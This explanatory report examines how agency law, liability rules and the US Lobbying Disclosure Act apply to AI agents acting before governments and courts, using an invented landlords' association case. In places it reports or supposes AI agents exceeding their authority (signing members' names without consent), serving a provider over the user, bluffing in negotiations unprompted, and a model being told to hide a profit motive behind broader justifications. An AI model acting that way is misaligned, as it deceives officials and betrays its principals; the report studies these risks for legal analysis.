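# Rules for AI agents that lobby, petition, sue or testify on someone's behalf

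## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for someone before a government or a court?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending an email or filing a form, with limited human supervision. People and organisations use AI agents, and the plainer chatbots that came before them, to write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations, request public records and prepare lawsuits. The law already governs humans who do this work for others. In the United States, many paid lobbyists must register, a lawyer needs a licence, and a witness at a trial testifies under oath. Legislators and judges made those rules for people, and they are now working out what to do when software writes or sends the documents.

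Officials are already complaining about the volume of AI-generated claims and requests. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand on public bodies across 11 jurisdictions in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload largely to AI-generated claims, and the Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. The collection can't prove that AI caused the surges or show how common they are, because it includes only cases that an official or a reputable outside source had already attributed to AI.

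### Two meanings of "agent"

In the technology industry, an agent is a program that gets something done. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes language models that work as "copilots", producing text on request, from agents that work as "autopilots" and take the actions themselves. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe the change as one of delegation: "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means." NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could already work on their own for hours and manage email and calendars. The line between agents and ordinary chatbots is blurry. Schmitz and colleagues count consumer chatbots as agents because these chatbots typically come with tools such as web search, but most of the cases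 behind their results involve a chatbot writing text.

In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts and legislatures consult. It defines agency as a relationship that arises only if both sides consent and that is fiduciary, meaning the agent must put the principal's interests first. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, defines an agent more simply as "a person who performs services for another person" under that person's control.

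Software fails this test because it is not a person. US law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can't consent to anything, and Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the threat of damages or lost pay, which disciplines a human agent, has no effect on software. They still want engineers to treat agency law as a list of harms to design against, and they expect ordinary software controls to restrain an AI agent better, in some respects, than liability restrains a human. Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic and think current AI agents cannot fulfil an agent's basic duties at all, including loyalty.

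Below, "principal" means the person or organisation being acted for, "legal agent" means a person who has agreed to act for a principal, and "AI agent" means software that acts for one. Someone who uses an AI agent has no legal agent and so is not a principal in the legal sense, but there is no better word.

The provider is the company, or often several companies, that builds or offers the AI agent. One may train the model, another host it and another build the product around it. The provider's interests can differ from the principal's. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the lower offer. A provider with its own business before a regulator would face a similar temptation to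 put its interests first when customers use its agent to write to that regulator.

### Lobbying, petitioning, litigating and testifying

Lobbying means contacting officials directly to influence what they decide. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, as set out in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, covers spoken and written messages, including email, made on a client's behalf to members of Congress, their staff or senior executive officials about matters such as legislation, regulations, contracts or nominations. Congress explained in the Act's opening section, the U.S. Senate's *Findings*, that responsible representative government requires "public awareness of the efforts of paid lobbyists". Knowing who is behind a message helps reveal paid influence. A legislator's aide will weigh a complaint about heating costs differently depending on whether a constituent wrote it or a trade association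 paid for it.

Petitioning goes through channels that are open to the public. A person can comment on a proposed rule, request government records, or ask an agency to make or repeal a rule. The federal Administrative Procedure Act entitles "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments", which the Center for Progressive Reform reads to mean that preferences count as well as facts. A rulemaking is not a vote, but officials do notice how many comments they get. A Southern California air-quality agency dropped a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving at least 20,000 comments that Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, calls AI-generated, though this is disputed. Officials therefore use names to work out how many people are behind a set of submissions. They can't tell this just from whether AI wrote the text. RadicalxChange's *Building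 the Canals Before the Flood* describes how supporters of a Sydney go-kart track used AI to help them send the city council 3,682 submissions on one application, when the previous record was 800. Those submissions may well have come from 3,682 real people. The name usually matters less for a records request, because most documents are the same whoever asks for them.

Litigating means asking a court for an order that binds someone. The court needs names to hold people to account, because its judgment binds the parties and a judge can punish the person who signed a filing if it contains invented cases or a baseless claim. A party may hire a lawyer or act alone as a self-represented litigant, but generally can't have someone without a licence act as the lawyer. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of acting as a lawyer without a licence. Schmitz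 and colleagues cite Shah and Levy, who found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share and average length of self-represented cases in US federal courts.

Testifying means telling a court or a legislative committee what one knows. Listeners use the witness's identity to judge credibility. They consider whether the witness was present at the events, whether an expert has the right training, and who paid for the expert's time. Courts also rely on an oath and on cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness. Committee hearings are less formal, and committees accept many written statements, but members still want to know whose experience they are hearing about.

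Whether a message counts as lobbying can depend on how it is delivered. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a written comment in a public proceeding or testimony to a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact, but the same text emailed to a congressional aide can be.

### The landlords' association

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A regulator proposes a rule that would require landlords to keep rented flats at or above a minimum temperature in winter and replace any boiler that can't maintain it. A landlords' association with a few hundred members opposes the rule. Its director connects an AI agent, rented from a provider, to the association's email account and membership list and types "stop the new heating rule". The agent can email legislators, file comments on the proposal, draft a lawsuit to file when the rule becomes final, and prepare testimony for a hearing.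 The case doesn't specify the level of government because the answers differ between Congress, a state and a city.

The instruction specifies a goal but not the means. Kolt discusses a commercial version of this problem, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks what unstated limits the user has set and when the agent should check back. The director's five-word instruction similarly leaves open whether the agent should write to every legislator or only the six who are undecided, and whether it may write in the members' names because it has the list. A new lobbyist would probably know to ask before using the members' names.

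### Three degrees of delegation

How much of this the association hands over to the software is a separate question from how capable the software is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, likewise distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how much it acts without its user) from its capability (how well it performs on tests). The association could use the same agent under any of three arrangements.

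The most familiar arrangement is drafting, in which the agent writes a letter and the director reads it, corrects it and sends it. In approved sending, the agent prepares forty emails and a comment, the director clicks "approve", and the agent sends them. In open delegation, the agent decides what to send, to whom and when, and the director finds out afterwards from a log or when someone calls to complain.

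*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale of five roles for the user, from an operator, who does the planning, to an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. It lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for the approver, the role just before observer. This is the weakness of approved sending, because a director can formally approve four hundred emails with one click when nobody has read them.

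As far as anyone can tell, people today mostly use AI for drafting. In almost all of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a model generated the text and a person handled the rest. They describe more sophisticated uses, such as an agent finding its own way through a government website, as "not yet evident". The cases are decent evidence that drafting has been the common use, but weaker evidence that the other arrangements are absent, because the volume figures stop in 2025 and an official often can't tell whether a person or a program submitted a web form. An agent that can manage an inbox for hours can also email a legislator. An early essay, Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying*, describes a hypothetical, aggressive form of open delegation in which an AI system identifies the key legislators, finds the weakest points in the policymaking process and works on them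 through direct messages and publicity campaigns.

Most existing rules fit little besides drafting, because they attach duties to things a human does, such as signing a filing, contacting an official or taking an oath. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, for instance, defines a lobbyist as an "individual". If the director reads and sends the letter, a human still does all of these things, and the AI agent is only a writing tool. Under approved sending, a human is still involved but may not know what the message contains. Under open delegation, the only human involvement may be a five-word instruction typed three weeks earlier.

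The rules also rely on the effort it takes to file. Schmitz and colleagues note that the cost of filing has so far kept "vexatious litigants", people who file many meritless claims, rare enough for courts to deal with one by one. An AI that only drafts saves a person the writing, but they still have to deal with the confusing portal, the deadlines and the follow-up calls. An agent that files and follows up by itself could remove that work too. Small savings in effort can have visible effects. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

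California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on records, open meetings and rulemaking, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's bill tracker (*SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This standard does not limit how much a person delegates, so it could permit a single letter that nobody read before an agent sent it.

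### Registration, disclosure and agency

Three families of rule bear on the landlords' agent, and they answer different questions.

Registration rules require lobbyists and their clients to be listed on a public register, so that the public, including journalists and rivals, can see who is paying to influence officials. Under the federal Act, the client of an association's lobbyist is the association, not its individual members.

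Disclosure rules are meant to let the recipient of a message know who or what is speaking and for whom. An email can disclose one of these facts without the other. AI-identity disclosure means telling the recipient that the sender is an AI system. California's bot law, as the California Assembly summarises it, partly addresses this by forbidding people to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Principal disclosure means saying on whose behalf, and with whose money, the message is sent. Under the U.S. Code's *Identification of clients and covered officials* (2023), anyone who lobbies a covered federal official orally must name the client if the official asks.

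Agency rules determine which person an act, a statement or a state of mind is treated as belonging to, and therefore who answers for it. Lawyers call this attribution. The rules also encourage human agents to disclose whom they act for. Desai and Riedl explain that a legal agent who makes a contract while hiding the principal's name or existence becomes a party to that contract and may have to perform it. An AI agent has no money and can't be a party to anything, so that incentive disappears unless the law places it on the principal or the provider.

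Courts also have rules on who may represent a party and who may give evidence. Complying with one set of rules does not satisfy the others. The association could be on the lobbying register and report every payment, while a legislator mistakes its agent's email for a note from a worried constituent. Or the email could begin by disclosing that an AI system wrote it for the association but still contain a made-up figure for the cost of a boiler, which leaves open who is responsible for that figure.

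## Who is legally responsible for what the agent does?

For most purposes, whoever uses an AI agent is legally responsible for what it does. If the landlords' agent emails a legislator a made-up boiler price, the law will usually treat the email as the association's own, as if the director had typed it. Rules that punish people only for what they knew or intended are harder to apply, because a director who typed a five-word instruction three weeks ago may know nothing about the email.

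Agency law is the obvious source of guidance, since its rules cover people who act for others and sometimes exceed their authority. A useful first comparison is a human lobbyist hired by the association to do the same job.

### When a human agent goes too far

A human lobbyist becomes an association's legal agent when both agree to the arrangement. If the association uses software instead, the software doesn't agree to anything, and the association's contract is with the provider. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect performance, as software terms already do, so the association may recover little from the provider if the product does something wrong.

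The next question is what the lobbyist had permission to do, which the American Law Institute's Restatement calls actual authority. A legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. Permission can be implied, as in a hypothetical from Desai and Riedl. A boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the courier, because the boss stressed the urgency and said nothing about the method.

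An instruction to "stop the new heating rule" implies permission to call legislators and write a comment, but hardly permission to sign three hundred members' names. Kolt explains that a legal agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes go back and ask. This test is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent believed. A court could instead ask what a competent human would have understood from the same instruction. That test gives the same answer about the members' names without requiring anyone to determine what a language model believed.

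Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the principal withdraws it, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the regulator drops the heating rule, a human lobbyist stops work, but an AI agent with a standing instruction might keep writing to legislators until someone switches it off. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require AI agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

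Agency law recognizes a second kind of authority, called apparent authority, to protect outsiders who can't see what a principal has told an agent in private. Suppose the lobbyist orders $8,000 worth of leaflets, although the director had set a $1,000 limit that the printer never heard about. The association must still pay if the printer reasonably believed the lobbyist had permission and that belief traces back to something the association did, such as giving the lobbyist its email account and letterhead. Apparent authority can outlast the lobbyist's dismissal, for as long as the printer has good reason to think nothing has changed.

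In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would apply the same rule to companies that present a chatbot or a negotiating program as their representative. US law already does most of this for contracts. Two statutes on electronic transactions recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" when no human reviews the deal. Gervais and Nay read the law to mean that the decision to use the system supplies the intent a contract needs. The printer would probably get its $8,000 from the association whether a person or a program placed the order.

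A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the director finds a comment that the lobbyist filed without permission and quotes it approvingly in the members' newsletter, the association can't easily disown it. Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so the association might still be able to disown the comment if it contained an invented figure that the director had no reason to suspect. But a director who endorses a comment knowing they haven't read it takes the risk of what is in it. The same could apply to a director who scrolls past four hundred sent emails in an activity log and lets the agent carry on.

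Liability also depends on whether the lobbyist names the association. If the printer knows whom the leaflets are for, the contract is with the association alone. As noted earlier, a lobbyist who hides the principal becomes a party as well, because the printer had no chance to judge whether the association could pay. The hidden association is still bound by the contract, and it can't rely on limits it privately set on the lobbyist's authority if the printer couldn't have known about them. If the lobbyist is an AI agent, the printer can sue only the association. These rules do little for a legislator who receives an email from an agent posing as a worried tenant, because the legislator hasn't made a contract with anyone.

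### What a human agent owes the principal

Human agents owe their principals loyalty, obedience and care. Loyalty means not taking benefits from others for work done on the principal's behalf, helping the principal's competitors, or using the principal's confidential information for other purposes, unless the principal agrees after hearing all the relevant facts. Obedience means staying within the authority given and following lawful instructions, so a lobbyist has no duty to follow an order to file false comments. Care means working as competently as similar agents normally do.

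Software loses nothing by breaking these duties. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, and sees a more ordinary threat to loyalty because private companies build the most advanced agents. An agent might pass on a customer's confidential information for use in marketing or in training new models. The landlords' association has reason to worry about this because its agent holds a draft lawsuit and a membership list. A duty of loyalty would offer little protection unless it bound the provider. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents and should adapt the tools it has.

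Agents in the legal sense must also tell their principals what the principals would want to know. Desai and Riedl think software could do this better than people, because a programmer can require it to report and leave it little room to disobey. They are probably right about actions, because a log can show that the agent sent an email at 3:14. It is harder to get the agent to report that the boiler price in the email was a guess. Kolt says it is an open scientific question how to find out what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately.

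### Can a program be a legal agent?

Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that a legal agent has to be a person in the legal sense, meaning something that can hold rights and owe duties. Companies and government bodies qualify, but animals don't. The notes to comment e cite a case in which a court treated a dog as the weapon in an armed robbery.

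The comment is weak because it describes programs only "at present", which meant 2006. Kolt points out that it cites a single article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. Powell adds that the comment and the article were written with simple automated programs in mind, which follow their programming and can't handle the unexpected. According to Kolt, Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's reporter, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Unlike those machines, an AI agent can be given a goal, such as stopping a heating rule.

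Several scholars would therefore apply agency law to AI agents. In a 2011 book that Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment, Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the law could regard AI agents as "constructive agents". Lauren Scholz suggests the same in work on algorithmic contracts. "Constructive" means that the law treats something as if it were so, which avoids the problem that software can't consent. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, this status would mainly protect the people who use programs or deal with them, and would give the programs few rights.

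The best reason to take seriously the view that agency law should cover AI agents is that it already has a sensible way to deal with surprises. Suppose an AI agent sells an association's minibus for $40. Under agency law, the association is protected unless the buyer could reasonably have believed that the association had agreed to that price. If the AI is treated as just a tool, the association may seem to be stuck with the sale. Agency law has always allowed for agents who use their judgment and sometimes depart from their instructions.

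Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law fails in the cases where AI causes the most trouble. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If a human lobbyist exceeds that authority, the victim can sue the lobbyist. If the agent is software, the association could say that it exceeded its instructions, leaving the victim nobody to sue except perhaps the provider. Treating the software as a tool is therefore stricter on the association than treating it as a legal agent. Legislators could make principals liable for unauthorised acts as well, but then calling the program an agent would add very little.

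Kolt avoids this dispute by using agency law only as an "analytic lens" to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has to interpret vague instructions, may serve someone else's interests, and may pass the work on to other agents. The usual remedies of pay, supervision and punishment may not work on software that acts very fast and has nothing to lose, so Kolt calls for new ways to monitor AI agents and to divide liability among the people who build and use them.

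Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly, partly because they fear it could lead to legal personhood for software and let companies avoid responsibility by blaming their programs. They would use agency law as a design guide instead. They trust software controls largely because of application programming interfaces (APIs), the defined channels through which one program makes requests of another. For example, an AI agent can't buy blueberries unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can limit what the agent does. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest.

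This works better for shopping than for lobbying, because a shop has money at stake and can refuse an order, while a legislator's inbox accepts email from almost anyone. The association would have to set most of the limits on the landlords' agent itself, for example by not giving it access to the membership list.

### How liability reaches a person or a company

The simplest approach is to treat the program as the principal's instrument. The association sent the email using software, just as it might have sent a letter using a printer. That makes the email the association's act, with no need to decide what the software is. Whether the association did anything wrong still depends on the rule it is accused of breaking.

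An early case came from Canada. Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but airline staff later said this was not allowed. Moffatt asked for $880, the difference between the fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot.

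British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was still just part of the airline's website, in a passage that *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Low, 2024) identifies as one of the two key ones. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

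The Moffatt decision doesn't bind American courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as an incremental milestone. The decision does show that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence. But Moffatt lost money by relying on the chatbot, while a legislator who relies on a made-up boiler price doesn't personally lose any, so the same kind of claim would rarely work against a lobbying agent.

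Moffatt won on negligence, and a negligence claim can also examine how someone chose, set up and supervised an AI agent. The association's critics would ask why the director connected the membership list, set no limits and didn't look at the log for three weeks. Because the claim concerns the director's own conduct, it works whether or not the program counts as a legal agent. The person suing still has to show what a careful user would have done, and there isn't much settled practice yet. The Regulatory Review also notes that causation is a problem, because AI agents can produce results that nobody programmed or anticipated.

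Employers face a stricter rule. They are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The Restatement defines an employee as a kind of legal agent, so the rule as written doesn't cover software. Gervais and Nay would extend its logic by treating a broad standing instruction to an AI agent like a broad job description, making the principal liable for whatever the agent did in pursuit of it. This would address much of Chesterman's worry. The main exception for human employees covers conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's, such as a driver's private errand. An AI agent that files dubious comments to stop the heating rule is still serving its principal's purpose, so the exception wouldn't apply.

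Product liability is the main way to hold the provider responsible. The claimant would argue that the product's design created a foreseeable risk which a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service and did not apply these rules to it. Gervais and Nay describe a shift away from that approach, citing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over a death linked to a chatbot. But product liability mostly compensates for bodily injury and damaged property. A misleading comment on a heating rule causes neither, so the agent's provider faces less risk from product liability than a company whose chatbot talks to vulnerable teenagers.

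### Knowledge and intent

Many offences require a particular mental state as well as an act. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks mental states from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness (consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk) to negligence. The federal law against false statements to the government, for instance, applies to people who lie "knowingly and willfully".

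A human lobbyist who invents a boiler price and submits it to a federal regulator knows it is invented. The lobbyist may be guilty, and so may the association, because courts can attribute an employee's or agent's state of mind to the organisation and have sometimes combined what several employees knew. When an AI agent invents the price, there may be no guilty mind to attribute, because the director believes the comment is honest and nobody else at the association has seen it.

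Gervais and Nay think the law can do more than this suggests. Courts can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from conduct. They also convict corporations, which have no minds. Someone who keeps pursuing the same goal and changes tactics when blocked appears to be acting on purpose. Gervais and Nay ran experiments to test whether AI agents behave this way.

In the first experiment, researchers told an agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It sometimes gave up, but when it did, it named the obstacle. It hardly ever repeated a command that had failed, and it succeeded most often when all four problems struck at once, apparently because patching wouldn't work and it had to find a new approach. In the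 second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They reached a deal every time and bluffed without being told to, for example by inventing limits on their budgets.

Gervais and Nay conclude that courts may sometimes treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They say courts should consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. People and companies would still be responsible. The law firm Jones Walker recommends that civil litigators use this argument to answer anyone who says the machine acted on its own.

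The experiments are weak evidence for a theory of intent. The task, building a web server, was harmless, and finding no drift in fifty trials is compatible with a true drift rate of up to about 6%. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Nay also has a commercial interest as founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which is building legal infrastructure for AI agents. The company has begun to score models for intentionality. In its *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, the average score rises from 7.39 for a Claude model from March 2024 to 9.48 for one from February 2026.

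The main objection is that persistence isn't desire, and better experiments wouldn't answer it. A chess program pursues checkmate through every obstacle, but nobody concludes that it wants to win. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also describes AI agents as goal-oriented, but doesn't claim that they want their goals, fear failure or enjoy success. Gervais and Nay agree that their results don't show desire, but argue that the law doesn't require it.

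For contracts they are right, because contractual obligations depend on what the other side could reasonably understand. Criminal punishment also expresses blame, and the software's persistence doesn't make the director any more blameworthy. A court that transferred the program's "intent" to the director would be convicting someone for an outcome they neither wanted nor knew about. Gervais and Nay reject criminal intent for AI systems and instead consider whether the people who deployed them were reckless.

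Experiments on AI agents can be evidence of what their users should expect. If agents are known to bluff in negotiations without being told to, a user who sends one to negotiate with a regulator can't be very surprised when it bluffs. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who sees a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids confirming it also counts as knowing it.

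A similar proposal, *Operational Agency* (2026), treats the goal that an AI system pursues as evidence of intent. If developers explicitly rewarded a system for getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. This seems right, but only because the reward shows what the developers wanted. A general-purpose agent that can write a newsletter or a lobbying email reveals much less about its developers' intent.

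### A lawful goal and an unlawful method

Suppose the landlords' agent files three hundred comments in members' names without asking any of them. The director gave the agent a lawful goal and the provider sold a general-purpose tool, but the software selected an unlawful method.

The association is legally responsible for the filings. They came from its account and drew on its membership list, and any rule that doesn't depend on knowledge or intent applies to it as if the director had filed them by hand. Members who object can reasonably complain to the association, and perhaps sue it for negligence, because it handed over their details. If they can't show a loss, they may not recover much.

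If the offence requires knowledge, however, the director has probably not committed it the first time this happens, and neither has the association unless someone else there knew. The answer changes if a member calls to complain and the director leaves the agent running. It may also change if the agent did the same thing last year, or if the director switched off its approval requests to avoid seeing what it was sending.

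The provider is even further removed from the comments. It would be at greater legal risk if it had advertised the agent as a way to produce hundreds of supporters overnight, or had ignored repeated reports that the agent signs other people's names. Without facts like these, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the provider knew about the comments.

Three hundred people's names could therefore end up on comments they never saw without anyone being guilty of an offence that requires knowledge. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly notes that it may be hard to hold a founder liable for what a team of AI agents does if the founder gives them their initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. Criminal law already allows some gaps like this, since an honest mistake by a human assistant isn't usually a crime either, but a human assistant would probably notice that they were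 signing three hundred names. The knowledge requirement also gives directors a reason not to read the comments, because a director who reads none can truthfully deny knowing what the agent is doing. The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to such a director only if they already suspected something.

Gervais and Nay suggest narrowly drawn offences for people who knowingly create unjustifiable risks by deploying AI systems, and they warn that broad ones could discourage useful work. For comments, a civil penalty might be enough. A legislature could require anyone who files in another person's name to keep a record of that person's consent, and fine those who have none. The regulator would then only have to ask the association for three hundred records, and would not need to establish what the director knew or what the software's goal was.

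## Does anyone have to register when an AI agent lobbies?

Often nobody has to register. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation that lobbies for itself has to register only if at least one of its employees counts as a lobbyist, which depends partly on how many hours the employee spends lobbying. If software does most of the lobbying, an organisation can write to hundreds of congressional offices without any employee counting as a lobbyist. The rules for people who work for foreign governments don't depend on hours, and neither does the EU's register.

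### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the Act, a client is a person or organisation that pays someone to lobby for it. An organisation whose own staff lobby for it is its own client. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. The individual must also spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. The registrant is normally the lobbyist's employer, and self-employed lobbyists register themselves.

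"Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and the planning, research and coordination that people do to support them. An employee who spends a morning collecting boiler prices for a colleague's meeting with a senator's aide has done three or four hours of lobbying activity without making a lobbying contact.

The same person has to pass both tests, as the political lawyer Kenneth Gross (2026) notes in *Compliance Webinar*. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. Lawyer A contacts officials but spends only 15% of their time for the client on lobbying, while Lawyer B spends 25% but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

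The financial thresholds for registration matter only if there is a lobbyist. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt if its lobbying expenses don't exceed $16,000 a quarter. Firms and organisations above these thresholds have 45 days to register. The thresholds are adjusted for inflation and will next change in January 2029.

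The Act also lists 19 kinds of communication that are not lobbying contacts. They include public comments, committee testimony, written petitions to an agency that go on the public record, and requests for a meeting that don't try to influence the official. The hours the landlords' association spends on a public comment may still count towards the 20%. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a communication on the list is a lobbying activity if it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts. If the director writes a comment partly so that staff can attach it to emails to Congress, the writing time counts.

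A tenant who asks a chatbot to write to a senator has nothing to register, because nobody is paying the tenant to lobby.

### Two hours a week and four hundred emails

Suppose the heating rule is federal, and the association asks one employee to run the campaign against it. The employee works 40 hours a week and spends two of them supervising an AI agent. Over a quarter, the agent sends 400 tailored emails asking congressional staff to oppose the rule. The association also pays $15,000 for a study of boiler costs to quote in the emails.

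The emails are almost certainly lobbying contacts, since the Act's definition doesn't specify who or what has to send a message. A lawyer might object that a lobbying contact must be "on behalf of a client", and that the association is a client only if it pays "another person" to lobby. That objection is weak while the association is paying an employee to supervise the campaign, but it would be stronger under open delegation, if the agent ran for months with nobody assigned to it.

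It is less clear whose contacts they are. If the employee reads and sends each email, the contacts are the employee's. If the agent chooses the recipients and sends the emails itself, the employee probably still made the contacts, because the law usually treats software as a tool. But the employee could claim to be like Lawyer B, who did background work and contacted nobody. These definitions, most of which Congress wrote in 1995, don't settle the question.

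The association is most likely to escape registration through the time test. Two hours of a 40-hour week come to 26 hours over a 13-week quarter, or 5% of the employee's time, and the threshold is 20%, or 104 hours. The agent's hours don't count. But 5% could be too low, because the employee must also count time spent briefing the agent, reading replies and phoning aides who want to talk. Four hundred emails might produce enough replies to fill eight hours a week, which would reach 20%, unless the agent answers the replies as well.

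The association's spending doesn't change the result. If the employee costs $60 an hour and the agent costs $500 a month, the campaign costs $18,060 including the study, which is over the $16,000 threshold. But the money test can only exempt organisations that employ a lobbyist, so exceeding the threshold doesn't require an organisation without one to register.

The association therefore probably doesn't have to register. If the employee had written the same 400 emails by hand, at 20 minutes each, the work would have taken 133 hours, or about 26% of the quarter's working hours. The employee would have been a lobbyist and the campaign would have cost $23,000, so the association would have had to register.

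An outside consultant, by contrast, might have to register, because the 20% threshold applies to the time the consultant works for that client. A consultant who spends two hours a week supervising the agent, and does nothing else for the association, spends 100% of that time lobbying. If the agent's emails count as the consultant's contacts and the fee is above $3,500 a quarter, the consultant has to register. The gap in the Act mainly helps organisations that run their own agents.

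The agent's provider probably doesn't have to register either. A company is a lobbying firm only if it has at least one employee who is a lobbyist for a client, and a company that rents out a general-purpose agent has no such employee. It might have to register if its staff chose which legislators to target and ran the campaign for the customer.

None of this is certain. The official guidance doesn't have the force of law, and the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which enforces the Act, could take a different view.

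### What a registered organisation reports

An association that already employs a registered lobbyist has to report its lobbying every quarter. Under the U.S. Code, the report names the client and its lobbyists, describes the specific issues they worked on, with bill numbers where possible, and lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It also gives an estimate of income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000 if over $5,000. It doesn't include the number of contacts or the names of the officials contacted.

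The cost of an AI agent belongs in the expense total because registrants must count payments to vendors and the time of employees who aren't lobbyists. But rounding the total can hide a $1,500 subscription. The rest of the registrant's report covers only what lobbyists did, so if a junior employee who isn't a lobbyist supervises the agent, the agent could email officials at an agency that isn't listed in the report.

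### How lobbyists use AI

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether a language model could do some of a lobbyist's work by judging whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 received a summary of each bill and the company's description of its business from its annual securities filing. It answered yes or no, with an explanation and a confidence score. It was right on 75.1% of 485 pairs of bills and companies, only about 20 more pairs than if it had answered "no" every time, which would have scored 70.9%. Its predecessor scored 52.2%.

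The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported a bill requiring Medicare to negotiate drug prices, a position most drug companies wouldn't want their lobbyist to take. Nay then told the model to propose changes that would increase the company's profits and justify them with broader reasons instead of admitting the motive. The next letter included a request that Medicare consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing when negotiating. The experiment didn't measure whether the letters would persuade anyone. Current models are far more capable, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but Nay's question about how to amend the disclosure laws is still open.

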